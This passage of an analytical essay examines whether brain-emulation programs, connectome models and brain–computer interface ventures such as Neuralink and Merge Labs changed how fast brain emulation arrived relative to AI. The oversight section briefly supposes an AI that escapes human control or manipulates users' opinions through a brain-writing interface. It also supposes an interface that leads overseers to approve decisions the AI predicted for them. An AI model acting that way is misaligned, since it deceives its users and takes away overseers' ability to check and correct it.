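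The experiment shows why lifelike behavior does not validate an emulation. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. For a walking fly, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(realistic walk | the brain model is right) ÷ P(realistic walk | the brain model is wrong)

A trained network between brain and body can make the second probability almost as high as the first. Their ratio is then close to one, so someone who watches the fly walk learns almost nothing about its brain.

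eLife published *The digital sphinx* with comments from three reviewers, who agreed with the warning but found weaknesses in the experiment. The team had not tried a random network. Worms wriggle rhythmically, so their wiring may have provided a useful rhythm. Less repetitive behavior, such as navigating by sight, might have been much harder to fake. One reviewer also asked how the team could have discovered that the model was meaningless if they had used a fly's brain and not known the answer in advance.

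Real wiring can also help a trained controller. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), researchers used the fly's connectome as the layout of a network and trained it to move a simulated fly. It learned faster and made smaller errors than the comparison networks, so the fly's wiring seems to suit its body. But the trained network may still solve the task differently from the animal, so the result is evidence about the layout, not about what each neuron does.

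### The same fly with scrambled wiring

One way to answer the reviewer's question is to compare the real wiring with a scrambled version, without training either. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did this in October in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used a newer map of 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord, and kept all the settings of Shiu's model. Two fixed rules linked the network to a simulated body. The team released 20 virtual flies in nine arenas, where the flies had to get around walls to reach 32 odor sources.

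| Condition | Share of odor sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Scrambled wiring, with each neuron keeping its number of connections | 18% |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body | 11% |
| Walking at random | 7% |
| Leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

(The mushroom body is the part of an insect's brain that learns about smells.)

The gap between the first two rows is the kind of evidence that neither Eon's video nor the sphinx could provide, but it shows less than it seems to. The fly turns toward a smell because one of the handwritten rules compares the odor on its left and right. The network supplies one number to this rule, and that number sets whether the fly approaches or avoids the odor, and how strongly. In a separate arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body found none. When the researchers fixed the number at a suitable value, the same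 flies found all three every time, so a constant could replace the mushroom body on this task.

We learn more about the wiring from the tests outside the body. Minnick and colleagues stimulated 15 pathways with known functions, and seven behaved as they do in the animal. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input. The sugar pathway was among the seven partly because Shiu's team had originally chosen the strength of a synapse so that sugar would activate MN9.

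Some of the failures had clear causes. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron, because the two communicate largely through an electrical junction that is missing from the map. When the researchers added the junction by hand, the pathway worked. Some steering neurons had no effect because they work by reducing activity on one side of the body, and the simulated network had no activity to reduce.

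The researchers also added plasticity by letting certain synapses in the mushroom body weaken when a punishment signal arrived while the fly was smelling an odor. Before training, all 20 simulated flies walked to the odor, and afterward none did. But they also came to avoid the odor when they were punished without smelling any, so they had not learned to connect the two. An odor activates 5–10% of the mushroom body's main cells in a real fly, but in the model about two-thirds of them fired whether or not there was an odor. The flies learned the association only after the researchers reduced the strength of one class of synapses to 15% of its original value.

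Part of the problem was that the software had predicted the wrong neurotransmitter for one large neuron, so the neuron excited these cells in the model, though it inhibits them in real flies. Correcting this neuron was not enough to bring the activity down to a realistic level. This is the most complete test so far of what a fly's wiring can do on its own, and it still needed measurements from living flies.

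### Few people and too little data

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including related work in neuroscience, hardware and software. Blue Brain alone employed more than 350 people over its lifetime.

The field's main bottleneck is data. Nobody has individually recorded 95% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In a mouse, microscopes can follow about a million neurons, roughly 20 times a second. Schons treats recording all 70 million neurons 200 times a second as the requirement for a whole brain, which would mean collecting 700 times as much data. Light also doesn't reach most of those neurons.

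Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google are combining a wiring map with recordings of neural activity from the same animal, as MICrONS did, but for a whole brain. They recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish during behavioral tasks, then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the researchers were still correcting the wiring map when Schons described their work.

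Focus has therefore made up for a lack of money only where someone else had already paid for the data. Shiu's group and Eon could build their models quickly because the fly maps were free to use, and FlyWire's mapmakers had relied on tools from the $100 million MICrONS program. OpenWorm's contributors were just as committed to emulation, but nobody had made the ion-channel measurements they needed, and they could not replace those measurements with software.

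Schons, who led the survey, estimates that the recordings and maps needed to emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, would cost about $100 million. He expects an accurate emulation of this kind within three to eight years. If it succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation to follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions.

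Schons allows that either project could easily cost ten times as much, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. His estimate for the human brain also assumes that mapping will keep getting cheaper. At today's prices, he puts a first human connectome alone at about $100 billion. His central date for the first human emulation is earlier than most results in Sandberg's 2014 model, which had a median of 2064, but his longest delay would push it into the 2090s.

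Schons does not expect AI to shorten this schedule dramatically. AI can trace neurons, but researchers still have to prepare and image real tissue, and chemistry limits how fast they can do it. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so, like Blue Brain's models, it would not be a copy of any individual.

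## Brain–computer interfaces funded as protection against AI

Even on Schons's schedule, the first human emulation is about two decades away. Brain–computer interfaces are much further along because they only have to exchange signals with a living brain, not copy it. They have also attracted funders who said they were worried about AI. Elon Musk gave that as a reason after co-founding Neuralink in 2016, but none of the governments behind the large brain programs did.

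### Musk's argument

On April 23, 2017, Musk tweeted that his aspiration for Neuralink was "to avoid AI becoming other" (Fortune, 2017). He explained what he meant in interviews for *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, an essay by the blogger Tim Urban on Wait But Why. Musk had told Urban in 2015 that nobody should build superintelligent AI. By 2017 he had concluded that his warnings were having no effect and that he should try to help AI turn out well.

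Elon Musk feared that a small group might monopolize AI, or that AI might escape human control. OpenAI, which he had founded with Sam Altman and others, was meant to prevent a monopoly by spreading the technology widely. Neuralink was meant mainly to address the risk of losing control.

Musk's argument depends on bandwidth, the amount of information a connection carries per second. People take in pictures and text fairly quickly but respond slowly, by typing with two thumbs on a phone. If the connection is that slow, Musk said, "the AI is just going to go by itself". With a fast enough connection, AI would feel like a third layer of a person's mind. It would serve the person as the cortex, which plans and reasons, serves the limbic system, which produces emotions and appetites. Billions of people with this extension would then decide the future together, and no one person or machine could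 easily dominate the rest.

He also did not want superintelligence to come "too far before being able to do a merged brain-computer interface". He was describing differential technology development in almost exactly Bostrom's sense, and he had the money to attempt it.

Musk gave the same reasons in later interviews. In 2018 he told Axios (*Elon Musk*) that the long-term aim was "symbiosis with artificial intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not have a monopoly on AI. In August 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*) that people could better align AI with their collective will if their output were a thousand or a million times faster.

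### Merge Labs and the smaller funders

Altman similarly wrote in a December 2017 blog post that a merger between people and machines was "probably our best-case scenario", because two separate species that both wanted to be dominant would come into conflict. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which announced its first funding round in January 2026.

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes brain–computer interfaces as a "natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI". It gives Merge Labs' mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to increase human ability, agency and experience. It does not mention protection from AI, and a commercial interest in new ways to use OpenAI's products would explain the investment equally well.

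Merge raised $252 million, according to Bloomberg figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*, and TechInformed put its valuation at roughly $850 million. OpenAI has not disclosed its share. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company grew out of a project at Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit research group that built an ultrasound brain-imaging device. Merge wants to use ultrasound and similar methods to reach deep into the brain without implants in the tissue. Ultrasound imaging usually tracks blood flow, which lags behind neural activity by a second or more, so Merge will need a more direct signal to get the high bandwidth it wants.

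The Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit, has stated the safety motive most directly. Besides holding its 2024 workshop, it has included neurotechnology among the subjects of its AI safety grants, which are tiny compared with Neuralink's funding.

Some researchers have moved from AI to interfaces for related reasons. Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a startup that trains models to turn brain signals into text using sensors outside the head. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) predicts that within a couple of years people will talk to AI mainly by thinking, and that AI will then be an extension of the user rather than a coworker they can't keep up with.

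### What patients can do in 2026

Musk expected Neuralink to have a product for severe brain injuries in about four years, as Toh (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers*. In May 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to begin testing in people (Fortune, 2025).

The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, had lost the use of his arms and legs in a 2016 accident. In January 2024 a surgeon in Phoenix removed a small disk of his skull, and a robot sewed thin threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. Software translates activity there into cursor movements. According to Vance in *The Merge*, Arbaugh had previously worked a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. Most of the threads soon slipped out of place, but after engineers changed the software, he controlled a cursor about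 twice as fast as anyone had before with an implant. Musk said only 10–15% of the electrodes were working.

On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had cleared it to start a pivotal trial, the late-stage test a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by then. The new trial is called LINK, and people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental and that Neuralink has not said how many people will join LINK or when it will end.

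Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) found that Neuralink led the field in funding and publicity but was far behind companies that had entered earlier. Neurotech Reports hesitated to call any company the market leader because hardly any had revenue.

| Company | Where the electrodes go | Regulatory progress in the US | A recent funding round |
|---|---|---|---|
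| Neuralink | On threads inside the cortex | Pivotal trial allowed, November 2026 | $650 million, June 2025 |
| Synchron | In a blood vessel next to the motor cortex | Early trial of six people completed, 2024 | $200 million, November 2025 |
| Precision Neuroscience | On a thin film on the brain's surface | Cleared for use of up to 30 days, 2025 | $102 million, December 2024 |

Synchron's device needs no hole in the skull, but its 16 electrodes pick up a much coarser signal than Neuralink's 1,024. In its American trial, the device caused no deaths or permanent disability in six patients over a year. That result is reassuring, but the trial was too small to reveal rarer complications.

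### The speech trial and its decoder

The best published speech result came from a university. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis described a 45-year-old man with ALS whose speech had become very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. On the second day of use, the system identified 90% of his words correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000, and over the following months it averaged 97.5%. He used it for more than 248 hours of conversation at about 32 words a minute. An earlier implant in San Francisco had reached 78 words a minute, but it got about a quarter of the words wrong.

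Much of this progress came from AI. A neural network first estimates which speech sounds the person is trying to make. The system then compares possible sentences W with the recorded brain signals x and looks for the one with the highest score:

score(W) = log P(x | W) + λ · log P(W)

The first term measures how well the sentence fits the signals. The second comes from a language model and measures how likely anyone is to say that sentence, and λ sets its weight. In a 2021 trial in San Francisco with a 50-word vocabulary, adding the language model cut the share of wrong words from about 60% to 26%. The Davis team also used a large language model to choose among the best candidates. Surgeons had been implanting its type of electrode in people's brains since 2004, but the team used more electrodes than the earliest trials, so software doesn't explain all of the improvement.

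Neuralink now has its own speech trial. Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* describes a participant whose words come out in the voice they had before their illness, though the company had not yet published full data.

### Implants are still slower than talking

Musk's argument needs interfaces that are faster than healthy people's hands and voices. To compare cursors, researchers show people a grid and ask them to select one square after another. The score in bits per second is

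B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − wrong) / seconds

where N is the number of squares. (One bit is a choice between two equally likely options.) Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8.0 bits per second, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. On a grid of 900 squares, 8 bits per second means about 49 correct selections a minute, after subtracting the mistakes.

Text needs a different calculation, because so much of it is predictable. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that a letter of ordinary English carries only about one bit. Counting five letters to a word gives these rough figures:

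| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking through the Davis implant | 32 | 2.7 |
| Typing, average of a large online test | 52 | 4.3 |
| Speaking normally | 160 | 13 |
| Reading silently | 240 | 20 |

Communicating at 32 words a minute is a major gain for someone who can't speak, but anyone else can talk to a computer about five times as fast, without surgery.

Better implants will narrow the gap, and Musk told Fridman that Neuralink might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years. But in a graph in his essay, Urban puts thinking at 30 bits per second, and in 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated about 10. If either figure is roughly right, a perfect connection could transmit deliberate thoughts at most two or three times as fast as speech. The rest of the megabit would have to carry something else, such as mental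 images. Musk's example is a bouquet of flowers, which a person can picture at once but needs many words to describe. Sending such images could be very useful to a designer, but it is less obvious how it would help someone supervise an AI.

Musk mentioned a possible drawback. Speech is slow, so people have to work out what matters most before they speak, and he expected faster communication to be "far more verbose".

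### Does slow communication limit human oversight?

To oversee an AI, a person has to take in what it has done, judge whether it is right and respond. Musk was mainly concerned with the last step, which is usually the shortest. If an engineer spends four hours checking a program that an AI wrote and then types a 100-word reply at 52 words a minute, the reply takes about two minutes. Sending it instantly would save less than 1% of the total time, and an engineer who only has to approve or reject the program needs to send just one bit.

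Faster input would not help much either. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second. We are limited by how well the brain makes sense of that information, which a faster connection alone would not improve.

Communication speed does matter for some tasks, such as steering a robot or giving short instructions to many AI agents at once. Bashkansky imagines an agent in 2027 that has been working on a research problem for more than a day. The user looks at a plot, a paragraph and some equations for ten seconds each, and the interface turns their vague reactions into requests for clearer labels, plainer writing and neater notation. This would be convenient, but ten seconds per item is too short to check whether the research is correct.

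In the same scene, the user makes coffee and briefly thinks about a lunch meeting, and the AI starts preparing for it without being asked. Musk had promised Urban that an interface would send only what its user chose to send: "If you don’t will it, it doesn’t happen." Conduit's imagined system sends thoughts automatically and fills in unclear ones by predicting what the user would probably say. The weaker the brain signal, the more of the message comes from the model. A patient can usually notice and correct a mistake in their own sentence, but a person overseeing an AI might end up approving a decision that the AI had largely predicted for them.

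A fast connection also doesn't determine which side controls the other. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and survive or die together, which probably explains their cooperation better than the speed of their connection does. An AI in a data center would not share its user's fate. Urban also worried that hackers could change a person's opinions through an interface that writes to the brain. An AI that had turned against its users could do the same. Current speech and cursor implants avoid this danger because they only read signals, but Musk's third layer would also have to write them.

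Musk accepted that a faster connection would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". That seems fair if the goal is ease of use. Overseeing AI, however, would require people to understand more, not just communicate faster, and no implant has made a healthy person better at reasoning. The closest results come from patients, such as a DARPA-funded study in which stimulation improved recall by about a third in people with epilepsy.

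### Medicine first

Proponents can answer that nobody should expect enhanced people yet. Musk said in 2017 that the first uses would be medical. He told Fridman that any new implant carries some risk, so the first recipients should be the people who stand to gain the most. He said the company could consider healthy customers once thousands of people had used the implant for years with minimal risk. Contrary Research describes the same plan in its profile of the company. This is a sensible way to develop an implant, and it means the lack of enhancement in 2026 is not in itself a broken promise.

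Musk's timeline is a bigger problem. In April 2017 he thought people without disabilities could be using the technology in eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well it worked in patients. MIT Technology Review wrote at the time that this was "not going to happen", because he had not explained how to get from crude recordings to a whole-brain interface. The ten years end in April 2027. Neuralink has only about 30 participants and has just received permission for its first pivotal trial.

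In 2017 Musk told Urban that he chose brain interfaces over genetics because a child takes twenty years to grow up and "We just don’t have that amount of time". By 2024 he expected the "futuristic cyborg" in another 10 to 15 years, between 2034 and 2039, which is 17 to 22 years after that conversation.

AI has advanced much faster over the same period, partly because of the same people. Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 and told Fridman that its computing power had to grow faster than everyone else's for it to win. Altman runs OpenAI. Both men have raised far more for AI than for the brain interfaces they had said should keep up with it, perhaps because they reasoned that others would build AI anyway.

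More money for interfaces could pay for larger trials and better electrodes, but it could not shorten the years of patient follow-up needed to learn whether an implant stays safe and keeps working.

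## Did funding change what arrived first? The cases compared

Backers of brain research could not speed up patient follow-up, among other things. The table compares the programs on the three questions asked at the outset: whether each met its aim, whether it made anything arrive sooner, and whether it changed the order in which emulation, neuromorphic AI and designed AI arrive.

| Program | Aim | Spending | Main result | Aim met? | Anything sooner? | Order changed? |
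|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain | Software replica of a human brain, later of a mouse brain | No published total | Detailed models of parts of rodent brains | Human no, mouse partly | Modeling tools and data | No |
| Human Brain Project | In public, a simulated human brain; in the contract, shared platforms | €607 million | Human brain atlas, EBRAINS | Simulation no, platforms mostly | EBRAINS, larger neuromorphic machines | No |
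| SyNAPSE (IBM's part) | A brain-like chip that learns by itself | About $53 million by 2014 | TrueNorth | Chip yes, learning no | Probably some low-power chips | No |
| BRAIN Initiative | Tools for measuring brains, then an explanation of thought | About $4.4 billion, 2014–2025 | Cell atlases, better recording | Tools yes, explanation no | Cell atlases | No |
| Brain/MINDS | Map of the marmoset brain | About $27 million in the first year | Atlases, modified marmosets | Mostly | Probably the marmoset maps | No |
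| China Brain Project | Brain science, treatments and brain-inspired AI | About $746 million for five years | Cell atlases | Science partly, leading AI no | Hard to tell | No |
| MICrONS | Better machine learning | $100 million | Wiring map of a cubic millimeter of cortex | Map yes, AI no | Tracing tools, and through them the fly maps | No |
| Worm and fly emulations | Copy of a whole nervous system | Small, no total | Models that reproduce a few behaviors | Not yet | Useful predictions for fly biologists | No |
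| Neuralink | Medical implants, then a merger with AI | $650 million in one 2025 round | Implants in about 30 people | Medicine partly, merger no | Perhaps faster cursors and more trials | No |

The "anything sooner" column is the least certain, because it compares what happened with something nobody could observe. The last column is easier to fill in. Suppose emulation is G years behind AI, and a program brings emulation forward by a years and, through spillover, AI by b years. The order changes only if

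a − b > G

Based on the median forecasts of 2014, G was about 14 years. A program that brought emulation forward by five years, with no spillover, would have clearly succeeded by the first two standards, but emulation would still have been nine years behind.

### Missing ingredients

Most of the missed aims depended on something that nobody had when the program began, and some of these things are easier to get with money than others. Computers were easy to get because chipmakers were improving them anyway. Funding can also produce measurements, but slowly. Seven years passed between the last recordings of the MICrONS mouse and the main papers about its wiring, although the teams were well funded and knew exactly what they wanted to make.

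Funders find it even harder to order an idea. IARPA got the map of a cubic millimeter of cortex it asked for, and DARPA got its chip with a million artificial neurons. But neither agency could specify the learning rule that was supposed to make the result intelligent, because nobody knew what it was.

Sandberg distinguishes two common patterns of progress. In many areas of research, the first studies bring large gains and later ones bring less, so extra money makes the most difference early on. Other technologies follow an S-shaped curve and need a lot of investment before their performance improves quickly. Emulation looks like the second kind, because a model with most of its parts does little that anyone would recognize as thinking. Funders therefore have almost nothing to show at each review during the early, flat part of the curve. The Human Brain Project had to agree on its purpose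 again at the start of every phase, which made it poorly suited to a period with so little visible progress.

### What it costs to redirect a scientist

Even when a prerequisite is within reach, someone has to work on it, and most of the people who could are busy with other work. Several laboratories in the Human Brain Project continued their earlier research under the project's name, and those whose research no longer fitted the plan protested. IBM took DARPA funding to develop a chip that would learn like a brain, but eventually built hardware for ordinary neural networks.

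Economists have measured this pull in American medical research, which has enough grants for statistical analysis. NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues calls for research on topics it chooses, with money set aside for the winners. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists change direction. According to the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), the data covered 2002 to 2009, and Myers measured the distance between a call and a scientist's earlier work by comparing the words in the two.

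Larger budgets attracted more applicants, but the similarity of a scientist's work to the call mattered much more. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the results, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

According to the abstract of an earlier version of Myers's study, shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract appears in *The elasticity of science* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Myers called this shift "a qualitatively small difference" in direction. ACSH's example of a small change is a researcher who switches from a vaccine against one virus to a vaccine against another, using the same animals and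 methods. Moving from electrode recordings to whole-brain simulation would be a much bigger change.

If a fourfold increase means an extra $1 million, the usual amount is about $330,000 a year and the amount needed for a small change is about $1.3 million. The Human Brain Project paid its 155 institutions less than €400,000 a year each on average. By this estimate, a whole institution received roughly what one American scientist needed to continue with familiar work, so it is not surprising that many recipients did that. The comparison is rough because research costs differ between countries and the dollar figure comes from the working paper. In the abstract of the published version, Myers wrote only that a small change takes "a substantial amount of funding".

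The effect may also be temporary. ACSH reports that the grants raised publication output by 16–24%, but that many scientists went back to their earlier interests when the money ran out.

According to Myers, the extra cost of targeted funding may be more than offset because the scientists who compete for these grants seem to be more productive. A call for proposals works mostly by finding good people already close to the topic, which is often enough in a large field. When the BRAIN Initiative wanted a census of brain cells, it could draw on thousands of geneticists. Emulation has no comparable pool of researchers, since fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

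These estimates describe established scientists deciding whether to apply for a single grant. A funder could instead train students or employ people for decades, but the data do not cover those approaches. Blue Brain did something like this and had little trouble keeping its staff on the subject, but it still did not have enough measurements.

### Where the results end up

Scientists who stay on the funder's topic may still produce results that help a different topic. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured how often this happens at NIH by tracing its grants to the publications they paid for, and then to the patents of drug and biotechnology companies.

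The researchers needed differences in funding that came from luck, because NIH may give more money to fields where a breakthrough already looks likely. They found such differences in how NIH chooses grants. Committees of scientists score the applications. Each NIH institute, which usually covers a disease or a part of the body, then funds the best-scored ones in order until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below that cutoff are about equally good.

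Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on either side of the funding line and assumed that each research area should win funding for half of its applications there. Suppose an area has ten applications in this window and seven are funded. That is two more than expected, so with an average grant of $1.6 million, the area has received about $3.2 million by luck. They did this for 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific field and year between 1980 and 2005, and compared the lucky areas with the unlucky ones.

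An extra $10 million in public funding led to about 2.7 more private patents, though the true figure could be anywhere from roughly zero to more than five. A second method, which used all the differences in funding within each area and not just those due to luck, gave an estimate of 3.2 with a much smaller margin of error. So public money produced inventions that companies would not otherwise have patented, even after allowing for private research it might have displaced.

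Many of these patents were for diseases other than the one funded. In the calculation based on luck, $10 million for one disease area produced 1.4 patents for that disease and 2.2 for others. (These two figures were estimated separately, so they add up to more than the overall estimate of 2.7.) The second method gave 2.7 patents for the funded disease and 2.3 for others. It is therefore safer to say that about half the patents were for other diseases than that most were. A patent is also not a treatment, and the same $10 million produced only about 0.08 patents on drugs that had reached late-stage trials or approval.

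Half is less discouraging for a funder who wants one technology to gain on another. NIH has 27 institutes and centers. If the 2.2 stray patents were spread evenly over about 25 other areas, each would gain about 0.09, far less than the 1.4 gained by the funded disease.

Emulation is in a worse position because many of its unintended results would benefit a single rival, neuromorphic AI. An average across unrelated diseases is a poor guide to two such closely related technologies.

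Still, the spillover that Bostrom feared has been small so far. The brain programs gave AI some cheaper hardware and a modest trick for making image recognition more robust. Brain researchers have gained much more from AI.

### Sixty million euros a year

The Human Brain Project received about €60 million a year ($67 million at the exchange rate Scientific American used). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, most of which now goes into data centers and chips. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, or about $83 million an hour. At that rate, they would spend the Human Brain Project's annual budget in under 50 minutes and its ten-year budget in about eight hours. Some of the money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but even a fifth of the total would be well over $100 billion.

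This comparison is unfair to the people who planned the project, who could not have known what AI companies would be spending in 2026. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at $14.57 billion in 2013, when the project began, which is still more than 200 times the project's yearly budget. That figure includes takeovers and share offerings, which often just transfer ownership. If only a tenth of it paid for new research and development, that spending was about 20 times the project's yearly budget. By 2025, corporate investment had reached $581.69 billion, forty times as much as in 2013.

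Public spending on brain research was not trivial next to public spending on AI. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in European public contracts for AI between 2013 and 2024, and $20.4 billion in American contracts and grants. The Human Brain Project's total is about 18% of the European figure, and the BRAIN Initiative's $4.4 billion is about 22% of the American one. The funding gap between the two fields came from private companies, which invested in AI because it had customers.

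Most of the large investments in AI came after its breakthrough. The network that transformed image recognition in 2012 ran on two gaming graphics cards, which any university laboratory could afford, and its developers did not outspend the brain programs to build it. A lack of money for brain simulation therefore can't be the original reason AI pulled ahead, although later investment in AI has made it much harder to catch.

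An AI-sized budget could pay for a human connectome. Schons estimates that the first one would cost about $100 billion at today's prices, and the four companies' spending for 2026 would cover that seven times. To emulate a brain, researchers would still have to find the rules of plasticity and record the activity of living brains, and making enough microscopes would take years.

Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each made a technology arrive earlier, probably by a decade or more, but he considers them bad examples because arms races drove them and they used a noticeable part of a superpower's budget. At its peak in the mid-1960s, NASA received more than 4% of US federal spending, while the EU's share of the Human Brain Project's costs was roughly 0.03% of the EU budget. Nobody has funded brain emulation on the scale of Apollo, so past cases cannot show that doing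 so would fail.

### There is no second Europe

This evidence doesn't show what would have happened if the European Commission had turned Markram down. Azoulay and colleagues could compare thousands of applications that narrowly won with thousands that narrowly lost. The Commission's competition had two winners and four losing finalists, each in a different field, so it doesn't allow a similar comparison.

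Research on how often people make the same discovery independently offers some indirect evidence. If others were close behind, a program brought its result forward only slightly. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure how often this duplication happens. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but the risk for any single project was only about 2.5%. A more recent study of protein structures, a field with unusually complete records, found that separate teams had worked on the same structure in 2.9% of cases.

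If the chance that somebody else makes a discovery is p per year, the chance that nobody has made it after 20 years is

(1 − p)²⁰

With p at 2.5%, the chance is about 60%, so a typical scientific result might easily go undiscovered for a generation. But discoveries that people expect to be important attract more competitors, which raises p. If p is 10%, the chance falls to 12%.

Lists of famous inventions support this. Of about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 that Brian Potter reviewed in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, 105 were described or seriously attempted by more than one inventor. In 72 cases, at least two succeeded or came close. Potter had to judge whether each effort was independent, and the historical record is often unclear. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* makes the stronger claim that almost every significant technology is invented by two or more teams at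 nearly the same time.

Brain research fits the pattern. Markram's human-scale simulation was a famous goal, and IBM, Fudan University and the team behind CerebroSim have each built one, at least by neuron count. Somebody would probably have attempted it without Blue Brain or the Human Brain Project. By contrast, EBRAINS and the marmoset atlases needed many laboratories to cooperate on unglamorous work, and no rival was about to produce the same thing.

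If this is right, a funder has the most influence over technologies that few other people are pursuing. Many people are pursuing human-level AI because its importance is obvious. Removing any one company or government from the race would probably not have stopped it, but might have delayed it, and a delay can be enough to change which technology arrives first. Potter's count shows that others were working on the telephone or the jet engine, but not how many more years they would have needed.

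Wars have produced something a little like a second Europe by cutting scientists off from each other. A study that Clancy describes found that during the First World War, scientists' citations of recent research from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the subjects of the two sides' articles drifted further apart each year. Soviet and American mathematicians were partly isolated from each other for decades. When contact resumed, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had defeated him for 20 years, and Diaconis learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. So even a large scientific community can miss things for a long time. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is fairly secure, while the branches and twigs depend on who happens to work on them.

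The national brain programs may not be independent of one another. Jorge Mejias, who joined the Human Brain Project in 2019, told Scientific American that Europe was probably among the first to set off the current enthusiasm for brain research. If the project inspired its rivals, it deserves some credit for their results, and the existence of those rivals is weaker evidence that the work would have happened anyway. But the American program does not look like an imitation, because Yuste and colleagues proposed it in 2012, before the Commission had made its choice.

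### Two programs that worked

The Human Genome Project is the favorite example of defenders of large brain projects. It began in 1990 with a plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. In 2003, the project announced that it had finished, two years early and slightly under budget. However, about 8% of the genome was too repetitive for its methods and remained unread until 2022.

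The Human Genome Project's scientists started with a technique that worked. Frederick Sanger had published a practical way to read DNA in 1977, and companies were already selling machines that automated much of it. The project mainly had to make the process faster and cheaper. Progress was also easy to measure, by counting the letters read and checking them against a standard of fewer than one error in 10,000. Twenty centers in six countries could divide up the genome without first agreeing on how cells work, and a biologist looking for one gene could use a finished stretch of DNA immediately. Brain simulation had no accepted test of success, and its pieces become a mind only when all of them are in place.

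The genome project succeeded by its own standard, but that doesn't show how much difference it made. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome within about three years, and the two sides presented their drafts together in June 2000. Celera used the public data, so it was not a fully independent competitor, but by the late 1990s somebody was going to finish sequencing the genome. The public project's more lasting effects were probably to improve sequencing tools in the early 1990s and to keep the sequence free for everyone.

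Solar power is a closer match for the strategy, because its backers wanted it to replace something harmful. Sandberg describes the regularity behind its success, which engineers call Swanson's law. The price of a solar module falls by about 20% every time the total number ever shipped doubles. After n doublings, the price is

P(n) = P₀ × 0.8ⁿ

where P₀ is the starting price. After ten doublings, 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, so a module costs about 11% of what it did at the start.

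Ten doublings multiply total output by 1,024. If total output grows by 30% a year, it doubles about every 2.6 years, and ten doublings take 26 years. The industry relies most on the funder while it is small, when each doubling requires few sales. Starting from one unit, the first doubling requires selling one more, while the tenth requires selling 512. Governments in Japan and Germany could therefore lower the price of solar a lot by subsidizing buyers while the market was tiny. By the time the doublings became expensive, solar was cheap enough for ordinary customers to pay for them.

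The curve does not prove that sales caused all of the fall in price. Lower prices also increase sales, and Sandberg lists several other contributors to the fall, including standardization and new materials. A subsidy that doubled output might therefore have lowered prices by less than the full 20%.

Brain simulation had no product comparable to the solar module. A solar panel half as good as its successor still makes electricity that somebody will buy, and its maker learns something from building it. Nobody manufactures brain simulations by the thousand, and there was no large market for slightly better simulated cortex. AI did have a large market, first for image search and translation and later for chatbots, and the revenue paid for the next improvement. Among brain technologies, wiring maps come closest to having a cost curve like solar's. The worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron,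 and a mouse's would cost about $1.40 per neuron if it can be mapped for the $100 million Schons hopes for. Most of that fall, however, comes from better software rather than from practice.

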